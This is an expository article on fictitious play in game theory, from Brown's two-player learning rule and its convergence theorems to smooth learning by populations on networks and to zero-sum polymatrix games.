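# Fictitious play between populations on a network

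## What is fictitious play, and when do two players learn an equilibrium by it?

Fictitious play is a model of how players learn a game by playing it many times. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as a forecast, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against that forecast. George W. Brown proposed the rule in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, and in print in 1951, as an algorithm for finding the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Economists later used it to describe behaviour. In the network version, each vertex of a graph is a large population, each edge is a two-player game, and every agent responds to its beliefs about all neighbouring populations at once. Most of the network theorems extend a two-player theorem.

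### Games and equilibria

A two-player game in matrix form consists of a list of actions and a payoff matrix for each player, $A$ for player 1 and $B$ for player 2. If player 1 picks action $i$ and player 2 picks action $j$, player 1 receives $a_{ij}$ and player 2 receives $b_{ji}$. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. Action $i$ earns player 1 an average of $(Aq)_i$ against a mixed strategy $q$ of player 2. A best response to $q$ is any action, or mixture of actions, that maximizes this average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies $(p^*, q^*)$, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

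Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each show one face of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 2 shows heads more than half the time, player 1 should always show heads. Player 2 should then always show tails, player 1 should switch to tails in response, and so on in a cycle. Neither player has a reason to change only when both show heads with probability one half, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

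### Brown's rule, round by round

Before the first round, each player puts an initial weight on every action of the opponent, as if they had already observed some play. Whenever the opponent plays an action, the weight on that action goes up by 1. The player believes the opponent will play $j$ with probability equal to the weight on $j$ divided by the sum of the weights, and chooses a best response to that belief. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that this is Bayesian updating for a player who thinks the opponent draws every action independently from one fixed, unknown distribution, provided the player's prior is a Dirichlet distribution. The assumption of a fixed distribution is false whenever the opponent is also learning.

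Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 starts with weights of 1 on heads and 0.5 on tails, and player 2 with 0.5 on heads and 1 on tails. The half units prevent ties. Eight rounds go like this:

| Round | Player 1's weights (H, T) | Player 1's belief in H | Player 1 shows | Player 2's weights (H, T) | Player 2's belief in H | Player 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.67 | H | 0.5, 1 | 0.33 | H |
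| 2 | 2, 0.5 | 0.80 | H | 1.5, 1 | 0.60 | T |
| 3 | 2, 1.5 | 0.57 | H | 2.5, 1 | 0.71 | T |
| 4 | 2, 2.5 | 0.44 | T | 3.5, 1 | 0.78 | T |
| 5 | 2, 3.5 | 0.36 | T | 3.5, 2 | 0.64 | T |
| 6 | 2, 4.5 | 0.31 | T | 3.5, 3 | 0.54 | T |
| 7 | 2, 5.5 | 0.27 | T | 3.5, 4 | 0.47 | H |
| 8 | 3, 5.5 | 0.35 | T | 3.5, 5 | 0.41 | H |

The players show heads-heads for one round, heads-tails for two, tails-tails for three and tails-heads for four, and run number $n$ continues to last $n$ rounds. After $n$ runs they have played $n(n+1)/2$ rounds, while the surplus of one face over the other in either tally is never more than $n + 0.5$. The surplus becomes negligible relative to the total, so both beliefs approach one half. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, each belief is within 0.01 of one half. The actions never settle, and by then the players are repeating the same pair of faces about a hundred times in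 a row.

The averages converged, so their limit had to be a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) show in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* that this holds whenever the frequencies of play converge. Suppose some action kept a positive share in the limit without being a best response to the opponent's limiting frequencies. Once beliefs came close enough to the limit, the player would stop choosing that action, and its share would fall to zero. This result leaves open whether beliefs approach equilibrium in a given game. If they approach the set of Nash equilibria along every path, the game has the fictitious-play property.

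Even when the averages converge, the players may earn less than the equilibrium payoff. In an example of Fudenberg and Kreps, two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both start with a weight of 1 on A and $\sqrt{2}$ on B, so both expect B and play A. The weights then favour A, so both play B, and they keep switching together for ever. The frequencies approach one half, the game's mixed equilibrium, which would pay each player 1/2 per round, but the players earn 0 in every round.

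The players fail to coordinate partly because they update simultaneously. In Brown's original algorithm they update in turn, and *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) traces how the later literature changed this to simultaneous updating. If player 2 in the example could count player 1's opening A before choosing, player 2 would play B, and the pair would stay at (A, B) and earn 1 each from then on. Nearly all modern results nevertheless concern simultaneous updating.

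### Continuous time

Many of the proofs work in continuous time. Let $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ be the running averages of the two players' choices up to time $t$, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be their current choices, with $b_1$ a best response to $q$ and $b_2$ a best response to $p$. Then $t\,p(t)$ is the integral of $b_1$ over time. Differentiating, and doing the same for player 2, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{b_1 - p}{t}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{b_2 - q}{t}.$$

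The factor $1/t$ reflects the fact that one more observation matters less as the tally grows. A new clock, $s = \ln t$, removes it:

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = b_1 - p, \qquad \frac{dq}{ds} = b_2 - q.$$

These are the best-response dynamics. The belief about each player moves in a straight line toward that player's current best response until some player becomes indifferent between two actions, at which point the target can change. The change of time scale affects only how fast the beliefs move along their path.

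In discrete rounds, the path overshoots each switching point by one step. The steps shrink over time, so play increasingly resembles the continuous version. However, Berger (2003) warns in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* that there is no general theorem for transferring results from one version to the other.

### Smooth fictitious play

Exact fictitious play has a jump in it: a tiny change in belief can flip a player from one action to another. Smooth fictitious play keeps the tally and randomises the choice, so that better actions are more likely. Suppose action $i$ has expected payoff $u_i$ under the player's beliefs, and the player picks probabilities $x_i$ to maximise

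$$\sum_i x_i u_i + \frac{1}{\beta} H(x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_i x_i \ln x_i .$$

The term $H$ is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The rationality parameter $\beta > 0$ sets how little entropy counts against payoff. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the maximum satisfies $u_i - (\ln x_i + 1)/\beta = \mu$ with the same constant $\mu$ for every action. Hence $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta u_i}$, and

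$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta u_k}} .$$

This is the logit response. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies believes that player 2 will show heads with probability 0.6. Heads then pays player 1 an average of 0.2, and tails −0.2. Player 1 shows heads with probability 0.60 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.98 if $\beta = 10$. If $\beta = 0$, the probability is one half whatever the payoffs. Players need not randomise deliberately to behave this way. As Fudenberg and Levine note, the same formula describes a player who maximises exactly but whose payoffs receive private random shocks from an extreme-value distribution.

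A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of mixed strategies in which $p$ is the logit response to $q$ and $q$ is the logit response to $p$. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the name in 1995; Fudenberg and Kreps had used "Nash distribution". As $\beta$ grows, QREs approach Nash equilibria, although some Nash equilibria, such as those in weakly dominated strategies, may have no QRE near them. At any finite $\beta$ the two usually differ, because players still choose every action with some probability, even one that always gives a lower payoff than another.

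In matching pennies, the QRE puts probability one half on each action at every $\beta$. Smooth players reach it in a stronger sense than exact players do, because once their beliefs converge, their choice probabilities converge too. In the long run, smooth players also earn at least nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual frequencies, however the opponent behaves. Exact players have no such guarantee, and the pair alternating between A and B earned less than this.

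### Where two players converge

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, settled the case Brown cared about: every two-player zero-sum game has the fictitious-play property. Her proof covers discrete rounds. In continuous time the argument is much shorter, and Ewerhart and Valkanova (2019), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, trace the approach back to Brown himself. Write player 1's payoffs as $A$, so that player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives, and define

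$$W = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (A^{\top} p)_j .$$

The first term is the highest payoff player 1 could get against player 2's average play, and the second is the lowest payoff player 2 could hold player 1 to, given player 1's average play. $W$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Between switches, the first term equals $b_1^{\top} A q$ and changes at rate $b_1^{\top} A b_2 - b_1^{\top} A q$ on the clock $s$. The second equals $p^{\top} A b_2$ and changes at rate $b_1^{\top} A b_2 - p^{\top} A b_2$. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels the common term and gives $dW/ds = -W$. So $W$ shrinks exponentially in $s$, or like $1/t$ in ordinary time. This makes $W$ a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction along the path.

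By Robinson's theorem, play converges to the set of equilibria, but when that set contains more than one point, play may keep moving within it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, constructs games in which it must. In one, each player shows heads or tails, and player 2 pays player 1 a sum of 1 if they match and nothing if they don't. Player 2 can instead opt out for a fixed fee of 1/4. In equilibrium player 2 opts out, and player 1 may show heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose heads has earned player 1 slightly more so far. While player 2 opts out, heads and tails earn the same amount, so heads stays ahead and player 1 keeps showing it until its share passes 3/4. Player 2 then shows tails until tails has earned player 1 more. Player 1 switches to tails, and the share of heads drifts down past 1/4. Moon proves that, for a class of such games,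 no way of breaking ties stops this drifting if player 1's average play starts outside the equilibrium set.

For games that are not zero-sum, Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges when each player has two actions. His proof relied on a particular rule for breaking ties, and in 1996 Monderer and Sela gave a two-by-two game where beliefs fail to converge under another rule. Beliefs in a two-by-two game converge under any tie-breaking rule unless the game is degenerate, meaning that some player is indifferent between two actions against one of the opponent's actions.

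Monderer and Shapley showed in 1996 that games with identical interests, where both players always receive the same payoff, also have the property. The intuition is clearest in continuous time, where each player's average moves toward a choice that is best for both players given the other's average, so the common payoff at the averages never falls.

If player 1 has two actions and player 2 has any number, continuous fictitious play again converges in every nondegenerate game. To prove this, Berger plots the share of the past in which player 1 used the first action on the horizontal axis, and that action's current payoff advantage over the second on the vertical axis. The path moves right above the horizontal axis, where player 1 uses the first action, and left below it. A path that failed to converge would have to circle clockwise without crossing itself, and so would approach a fixed polygon.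 Berger uses similar triangles to show that any such polygon would imply another with two fewer sides, and eventually one with four sides, which cannot exist. He states that the result extends to discrete rounds but omits the calculation.

### Shapley's game

Fictitious play can fail to converge when each player has three actions. Shapley gave an example in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). Each player names 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for naming the same number as player 2. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 for naming the number just before player 1's, where 3 comes before 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability one third.

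If play starts at (1, 1), player 2 does better with 3 and eventually switches to it. Player 1 follows to 3, player 2 moves on to 2, and play cycles through (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1) before returning to (1, 1). Each run at one pair of choices lasts longer than the run before. While the players are at (1, 1), number 1 builds up a lead over number 3 in player 1's accumulated payoffs. After player 2 switches to 3, player 1 stays at 1 until that lead has gone. This gives an inequality between the lengths of the two runs, and Shapley chains six such inequalities around the cycle to show that, for a class of payoffs with the same ordering, the runs grow at least exponentially. In the example with zeros and ones, each run is eventually about 1.466 times as long as the last (the number solves $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$), so runs grow almost tenfold per cycle.

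That growth rate distinguishes this game from matching pennies, where the runs also lengthen, but more slowly. In matching pennies, a run of 100 rounds at the end of 5,050 is 2 per cent of the record and hardly moves the average. In Shapley's game, the run that has just ended always makes up about 32 per cent of the record, so the averages keep swinging around the equilibrium at a distance. Shapley thought a failure needed elements of both coordination and competition, and the example has both. The cycle visits only the six outcomes in which one player earns 1 and avoids the three in which neither does, so together the players earn more than they would in equilibrium, but they compete over who earns the 1.

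The cycle persists in continuous time and under a different way of breaking ties. A little randomness does not remove it either. In their survey, Fudenberg and Levine report a theorem of Hofbauer and Hopkins that the mixed equilibrium stays unstable in symmetric versions of Shapley's game when both players use the same slightly smoothed response. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002, however, that smooth play converges in zero-sum games and in potential games, which include games with identical interests.

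### Why a large population helps

As a description of two people who meet again and again, the rule has an awkward gap: neither tries to influence the other. Fudenberg and Kreps give a game with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row 2 is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. If player 1 considers only the current round, player 1 plays row 2, player 2 learns to answer with column 1, and player 1 earns 2. A patient player 1 would play row 1 every time. Player 2, following the tally, would eventually play column 2, and player 1 would earn 3. A player who understands that the opponent uses fictitious play therefore has a motive to stop using it themselves.

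Players have less reason to try to influence an opponent's future play when the population is large. Fudenberg and Kreps imagine five thousand players in each role, matched at random and unaware of how their current opponents behaved before. One group might play at a time while everybody sees what it does, or everybody might play and then be told what share of the whole population chose each action. Each agent might instead remember only its own encounters, which Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) describe as common in laboratory experiments. In all of these settings, a sacrifice made today to teach an opponent a lesson mostly benefits strangers, so treating the opponents' behaviour as given is close to sensible. Fudenberg and Kreps offer this as plausible intuition and leave open whether it has a firm formal basis.

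A population also makes mixed strategies easier to interpret. A player can believe that an opponent will show heads with probability two thirds without assuming that anyone randomises, because two thirds of the population may always show heads and the rest always tails.

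## How do populations on a graph form beliefs and respond to them?

Two large populations whose members meet at random form the smallest network, with two vertices and one edge. When a population has several neighbours, the action that does best against one may do badly against another, a problem that does not arise in two-player games. *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023) extends smooth fictitious play to this case.

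### The game on a graph

In a population network game, the graph is connected, each population is so large that no single member affects its average behaviour, and all members of population $i$ choose from the same finite list of actions. The two-player game on the edge between populations $i$ and $j$, called the edge game, has payoff matrix $A_{ij}$ for agents of $i$ and $A_{ji}$ for agents of $j$. No edge joins a population to itself. Hu and colleagues compare this to a battle between several armies, where soldiers of the same army do not fight each other. (A later section adds play within a population.)

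In an earlier version of the paper, *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (2023), they pair agents at random, so that in every round an agent meets one agent from each neighbouring population. The agent chooses one strategy, pure or mixed, and uses it in all of these meetings. If an agent of population $i$ plays $x_i$ and the neighbouring populations play $x_j$, the agent's expected payoff is the sum over the edges at $i$:

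$$r_i = \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} x_i^{\top} A_{ij}\, x_j .$$

The edge games are linked because each agent must use the same strategy against all its neighbours. If agents could choose a separate action for each neighbour, they would maximise each term of the sum separately. Each edge game would then evolve independently, and the two-player theorems would suffice to analyse the network.

For an example, take three populations in a row, each choosing between H and T. An agent in the middle population earns 1 by matching the agent from population 1, and another 1 by mismatching the agent from population 3. With H listed first, the middle population's payoff matrices are

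$$A_{21} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{23} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose agents in both outer populations, 1 and 3, earn 1 by matching the middle population. A middle agent can do well against both if populations 1 and 3 behave differently, but if they behave alike, the agent loses on one edge whatever it gains on the other.

### One round of learning

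As in Brown's rule, beliefs are shares of a tally, but agents keep a separate tally for each neighbour. An agent's weight on action $a$ of population $j$ is $\kappa_{j,a}$, and its belief $\mu_{j,a}$ is that weight's share of the total for population $j$. Before the first round, the weights for each neighbour add up to the initial weight $\lambda$, which Hu and colleagues assume is the same for every agent. Suppose $\lambda = 4$ and the middle agents believe population 1 plays H with probability 0.8 and population 3 plays H with probability 0.3. Their weights on H and T are then 3.2 and 0.8 for population 1, and 1.2 and 2.8 for population 3.

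Next, the agent computes each action's expected payoff, summed over all its neighbours. For action $a$, this is $u_{i,a} = \sum_j (A_{ij}\mu_j)_a$. A middle agent expects H to match population 1 with probability 0.8 and mismatch population 3 with probability 0.7, so the expected payoff of H is 1.5. The expected payoff of T is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$.

The agent then applies the logit rule to these totals. With $\beta = 2$, a middle agent plays H with probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, about 0.88. If population 1 were the only neighbour, the probability would be 0.77. Because payoffs add up, agents with many neighbours can respond very sharply. If an agent plays the same edge game with ten neighbours that all behave alike, the payoff differences are ten times as large as with one, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Hu and colleagues use the logit rule for clarity. Their results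 also hold if another strictly concave function replaces the entropy term, as long as its gradient grows without limit near the boundary, which keeps every action's probability above zero.

After the round, every agent sees the average strategy $\bar{x}_j$ of each neighbouring population and adds $\bar{x}_{j,a}$ to the tally $\kappa_{j,a}$ for each action $a$. The agent therefore divides one unit among the actions in proportion to their use, whereas Brown's rule adds the whole unit to the action the opponent just played. In a very large population, the share of agents playing H is practically equal to the average probability of H, so the observation contains no sampling noise. Hu and colleagues liken it to a published statistic, such as a state's average household income. Agents who cannot see such averages need another rule, described in a later section.

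Consider an agent in population 1 who starts with a belief of 0.5 about the middle population, or a weight of 2 on each action. After the first round the weights are 2.88 and 2.12, and the belief in H has moved to $2.88/5$, or about 0.58. If population 3 starts with the same belief, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Middle's belief that population 1 plays H | Middle's belief that population 3 plays H | Middle plays H | Outer populations' belief that the middle plays H | Outer populations play H |
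|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(The last two columns look the same only because, at $\beta = 2$ and with these payoffs, the logit response to a belief near one half nearly equals the belief.)

The outer populations always play alike here because they respond to the same belief with the same payoffs. The gap between the middle agents' two beliefs therefore reflects only their initial weights, and it shrinks from 0.5 to $2/(4+t)$ after $t$ rounds. A middle agent's expected gain from playing H instead of T is twice this gap, so it shrinks too. Beliefs and play in all the populations drift toward one half. After 100 rounds, the middle population plays H with probability 0.52, but the outer populations still expect 0.56 because their tallies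 include the early rounds.

### The belief equation

Suppose that everyone with a belief about population $i$ has the same belief, $\mu_i$. The vectors $\mu_i$, one per population, then describe the whole state of the system, and all members of population $i$ play the same $x_i$. Earlier analyses of smooth fictitious play made this assumption for everyone in a given role, as Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) point out in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*. On a graph, it must cover all the neighbours of $i$, who may belong to different populations. A later section deals with agents who start out with different beliefs.

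After $t$ rounds the weights on population $i$'s actions add up to $\lambda + t$, so the weight on each action is $\lambda + t$ times the belief. Adding the latest observation gives

$$(\lambda + t + 1)\,\mu_i(t+1) = (\lambda + t)\,\mu_i(t) + x_i(t).$$

Subtracting $(\lambda+t+1)\,\mu_i(t)$ from both sides and dividing by $\lambda + t + 1$ leaves

$$\mu_i(t+1) - \mu_i(t) = \frac{x_i(t) - \mu_i(t)}{\lambda + t + 1}.$$

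So the belief moves a fraction $1/(\lambda+t+1)$ of the way toward what the population has just done. In the example, that was one fifth of the distance from 0.5 to 0.88. To get to continuous time, Hu and colleagues let a step last $\delta$ instead of 1, make only a fraction $\delta$ of the change in each step, and let $\delta$ go to zero:

$$\frac{d\mu_i}{dt} = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\lambda + t + 1}.$$

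The belief $\mu_i$ is what the neighbours of population $i$ expect it to play, and $x_i$ is population $i$'s logit response to its beliefs about those neighbours. In the row of three populations, $\mu_2$ moves toward $x_2$, which depends on $\mu_1$ and $\mu_3$. In turn, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_3$ move toward $x_1$ and $x_3$, which depend on $\mu_2$.

With time rescaled to $s = \ln(\lambda + t + 1)$, the equation becomes $d\mu_i/ds = x_i - \mu_i$. These are the best-response dynamics of the previous section, with a logit response in place of an exact one. The initial weight no longer appears, so in continuous time it affects how fast beliefs change but not the path they follow. If a population kept playing the same strategy, its neighbours' belief would move halfway to that strategy in $\lambda$ rounds. The 1 in the denominator also affects only the speed. It comes from using rounds of length one,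 and counting only $\delta$ of an observation in a step of length $\delta$ would give $\lambda + t$ instead.

This depends on everyone having the same $\lambda$. If agents had a $\lambda$ of 4 for one neighbour and 400 for another, their beliefs about the first would change much faster in the early rounds than their beliefs about the second, and the system could follow a different path.

### Where beliefs come to rest

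Beliefs stop moving only when $x_i = \mu_i$ for every population, so that each one plays exactly what its neighbours expect. Putting this into the logit rule gives

$$x_{i,a} = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta \sum_{j} (A_{ij}x_j)_a\big)}{\sum_b \exp\!\big(\beta \sum_{j} (A_{ij}x_j)_b\big)} \quad \text{for every population } i \text{ and action } a.$$

Each population's play is then the logit response to its neighbours' actual play, so the populations are at a QRE of the network. Conversely, if beliefs and play both start at a QRE, observed play always matches beliefs, so neither changes. The rest points of the belief equation are therefore exactly the QREs. At least one always exists, because the logit rule is a continuous map from the set of strategy profiles to itself and so has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

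The row of three populations has only one QRE, and it is the same at every $\beta$. The outer populations face the same payoffs, so $x_1 = x_3$ in any QRE. The middle agents then earn the same payoff from H and T, so they play each with probability one half, and the outer populations respond by doing the same.

None of this guarantees that beliefs reach a QRE. It is also hard to judge from a simulation whether they have, because the factor $1/(\lambda + t + 1)$ makes beliefs change more slowly over time even when $x_i$ stays far from $\mu_i$. After 10,000 rounds, a single observation can't move any belief by more than 0.0001.

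### One player at each vertex

Ewerhart and Valkanova instead put a single player at each vertex, and the players choose exact best responses. Player $i$ has a list of possible bilateral strategies for each neighbour $j$ and may use different ones against different neighbours, but only some combinations are allowed. For example, a country with two planes and two hostile neighbours could send both planes to one border, both to the other, or one to each, but could not send two to each. Budgets restrict combinations in the same way, as do rules that require a seller's prices to be consistent across platforms.

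When all combinations of actions are allowed, the network splits into separate two-player games. Hu and colleagues' model is at the opposite extreme, because each player must use the same action against every neighbour. Any game in Ewerhart and Valkanova's framework can be rewritten in this form by treating each full plan as a single action, although the framework looks more general. They write the payoffs this way in their proofs, with a matrix for each edge whose rows and columns are full plans. The main drawback is that the number of plans can grow quickly with the number of neighbours.

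Using an exact best response instead of a logit response makes a bigger difference. A logit response is a single strategy that varies smoothly with beliefs, so the belief equation has one path from each starting point. A player who uses an exact best response and is indifferent between two actions may choose either or mix them, so several paths can start from the same point, and a convergence theorem has to cover them all. Ewerhart and Valkanova also start the process without initial weights. In continuous time, players may do anything before time 1 and must play a best response to the record from then on. The play before time 1 has the same role as $\lambda$ imagined observations.

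### Correlation between neighbours

An agent who keeps a separate tally for each neighbour loses information about how the neighbours' actions are correlated. Suppose the middle agent in the row of three has seen populations 1 and 3 each play H half the time, always in the same rounds. The agent's tallies would be the same if the two populations had varied independently, but in many games the difference would affect the agent's best response.

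Correlation between the neighbours' actions doesn't change the middle agent's expected payoff here. When both neighbours play H, the middle agent earns 1 from H by matching population 1. When both play T, H again earns 1, by mismatching population 3. The average is 1. If the neighbours instead vary independently, H earns 2, 1, 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the average is still 1. This holds in general because the payoff is a sum with one term per edge, and each term depends on only one neighbour. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are correlated.

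Ewerhart and Valkanova use this to show that players with joint beliefs, who record the combinations of actions their neighbours play, have the same best responses as players with separate beliefs. A sequence of play is therefore fictitious play with joint beliefs exactly when it is fictitious play with separate ones. The argument also covers logit responses, since these depend only on expected payoffs. Using separate beliefs greatly reduces the numbers to track. With ten neighbours and two actions each, a joint belief requires 1,023 numbers and separate beliefs require ten.

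The argument would fail if payoffs did not add up edge by edge. Suppose the middle agent earned 1 only by matching population 1 and mismatching population 3 in the same round. It would never earn 1 if those neighbours always acted alike, but it would earn 1 a quarter of the time if they varied independently.

Correlation does not affect choices, but it may remain in the record. For example, the two players in the previous section who kept switching together between A and B left a record containing only (A, A) and (B, B). Ewerhart and Valkanova therefore use a weaker definition of convergence for joint beliefs. It requires each player's own long-run frequencies to be a best response to the neighbours' joint record, which may stay correlated.

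Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, found a parallel result for players who record even less. ("Polymatrix game" is another name for a network game with one player at each vertex.) In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, not on who they are, and Kara and Başar's players track only these counts. Suppose two opponents always choose the same one of two actions, and each action half the time. A player who tracks counts expects either both or neither to choose A, while a player with separate beliefs thinks there is an even chance that exactly one will. Each action still has the same expected payoff under both forecasts because payoffs are again sums over opponents. Learning from counts therefore converges under the same conditions as ordinary fictitious play. It also makes the game easier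 to learn for players who don't know their payoffs in advance. With five players and three actions, each player has 45 payoff entries to estimate instead of 243.

### Turning a star into a two-player game

The first convergence results for networks of this kind were for star networks. *Fictitious play in 'one-against-all' multi-player games* (Sela, 1999) considers a central player who plays a two-player game against each of several outer players and must use the same strategy in every game. The outer players do not play each other. According to Ewerhart and Valkanova, Sela replaced the outer players with a single player whose action lists one action for each outer player and whose payoff is the sum of their payoffs.

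Merging the outer players into one leaves everybody's choices unchanged. Each outer player's payoff depends only on their own action and the centre's, so the merged player maximises the sum of the outer players' payoffs by choosing for each what that player would have chosen alone. The centre now holds one joint belief over lists of the outer players' actions instead of a separate belief about each player, which leads to the same best responses. With a suitable rule for breaking ties, discrete fictitious play is identical in the two games.

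Two-player theorems then apply to the star. If every edge game is zero-sum, so is the merged game, and Robinson's theorem gives convergence. Sela also proved convergence when all edge games are potential games, and when they all have two actions per player. Berger's theorem for games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number also applies to the merged game when the centre has two actions and the merged game is nondegenerate.

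The merging step of this method works on some networks that aren't stars, though Ewerhart and Valkanova remark that it is not obvious how to apply the method to such networks. In a square, opposite corners do not play each other, so merging each opposite pair gives a two-player game with the same learning paths. The same merging works on any network whose vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group.

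A triangle has no such split. If players 1 and 2 become one player, that player takes into account how 1's action affects 2's payoff. Player 1 alone would ignore this effect, so the best responses change.

Even where merging works, the merged game must belong to a class for which convergence has been proved. This is easier to arrange on a star, because each outer player has only one edge. Multiplying that player's payoffs by a positive constant can make them fit the centre's without changing any choice. On a square, each player has two edges, which may need different constants.

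### Edge games are a poor guide to the network

Checking each edge game for the fictitious-play property does not show whether the whole network has it. Sela found counterexamples in both directions. Ewerhart and Valkanova report that a network may lack the property even when its edge games have it, although one may first have to remove weakly dominated strategies to see this. A network may also have the property when none of its edge games does.

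A star with two outer players and exact best responses shows how each can happen. The centre plays Shapley's three-number game against outer player 1, with a bonus of 2 for naming 1. Naming 1 is always the centre's best choice, so this edge game converges on its own. Outer player 2 has only one action, and in that edge game the centre gets a penalty of 2 for naming 1. This game also converges on its own, since the centre avoids 1. In the network, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so the centre and outer player 1 are playing Shapley's original game, and their beliefs can cycle forever.

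For the other direction, let each outer player earn 1 for naming the number just before the centre's, where 3 again comes before 1. The centre earns 1 for naming the same number as outer player 1, and another 1 for naming the number just before outer player 2's. The first edge game is Shapley's, and the second is Shapley's with the numbers relabelled, so neither has the fictitious-play property. But the outer players have the same payoffs and see the same record of the centre's play, so if they start with the same beliefs and break ties the same way, they always name the same number. If the centre names the number just after theirs, it earns 0 and each of them earns 1. Otherwise it earns 1 and they earn 0. The centre's payoff and either outer player's therefore always add up to 1. Such a game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, so by Robinson's theorem the beliefs converge.

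## Does learning reach equilibrium when the whole network is zero-sum?

A condition on all payoffs together can determine whether a network has the fictitious-play property, although conditions on single edges do not. If all players' payoffs always sum to zero, exact fictitious play approaches the set of Nash equilibria on any graph, and smooth fictitious play approaches a single QRE. Both proofs work by tracking the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy.

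### Zero-sum networks

A network game is zero-sum if all players' payoffs add up to zero whatever actions they choose. The simplest way to build one is to make every edge game zero-sum. For example, put players 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of a triangle and have each pair play matching pennies. Each player wants to match the next player around the triangle and differ from the previous one, so player 1 wants to match player 2 and differ from player 3. On each edge the winner takes 1 from the loser, and each player must show the same side of the coin to both neighbours. Merging players turned the star into a two-player game, but it does not do so for the triangle, so Robinson's theorem does not cover this game.

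Payoffs can also sum to zero across a whole network without summing to zero on each edge. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between evaders and inspectors. Each evader picks an exit, and each inspector is responsible for several exits but can watch only one. If the evader's exit is being watched, the inspector responsible for it wins 1. Otherwise, the evader wins 1. The payoffs on the edge between an evader and an inspector therefore total 1 if the evader picks one of that inspector's exits, and 0 if not. Across the whole network, the payoffs always total the number of evaders. Subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's choices.

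The edge totals vary only because of how each player's payoff is divided among its edges. With four inspectors, we can subtract 1 from the evader's payoff on the edge to the inspector responsible for the chosen exit and add 1/4 to it on each of the four edges. The evader's overall payoff stays the same, but the payoffs on every edge now sum to 1/4. Cai and colleagues prove that every zero-sum network can be rewritten to have a constant total on every edge without changing any player's payoff. If two neighbours both change their actions, each change affects the other edges separately. Since the network's total must stay at zero, the total on the edge between the two neighbours must be a sum of two parts, each depending on only one of their actions. These parts can be moved to other edges.

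### What carries over from two players

Let $\mu_i$ be player $i$'s mixed strategy, and let $u_i(a, \mu)$ be the payoff player $i$ expects from action $a$ when the neighbours play according to $\mu$, summed over the edges. Player $i$ could gain the difference between the best action's payoff and the payoff from $\mu_i$. Adding these gains over all players gives

$$L(\mu) = \sum_i \Big[\max_a u_i(a,\mu) - u_i(\mu_i,\mu)\Big] = \sum_i \max_a u_i(a,\mu).$$

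The second equality holds because the payoffs at $\mu$ sum to zero. $L$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when nobody can gain, which is at a Nash equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium therefore means minimising $L$. Cai and colleagues do this with a linear program, which chooses $\mu$ and one number $w_i$ per player:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to } w_i \ge u_i(a,\mu) \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } a.$$

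The linear program's optimal solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. Its minimum is zero because Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues also prove that the minimum is zero using linear-programming duality, without Nash's theorem. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is hard even with two players.

In the triangle, let $\mu_i$ be the probability that player $i$ shows heads. Player 1 earns an average of $2(\mu_2 - \mu_3)$ from heads and the negative of that from tails, so player 1's best payoff is $2|\mu_2-\mu_3|$. $L$ is the sum of the three players' best payoffs, which equals four times the gap between the largest and smallest of the three probabilities. The equilibria are therefore all the profiles in which the three players show heads with the same probability.

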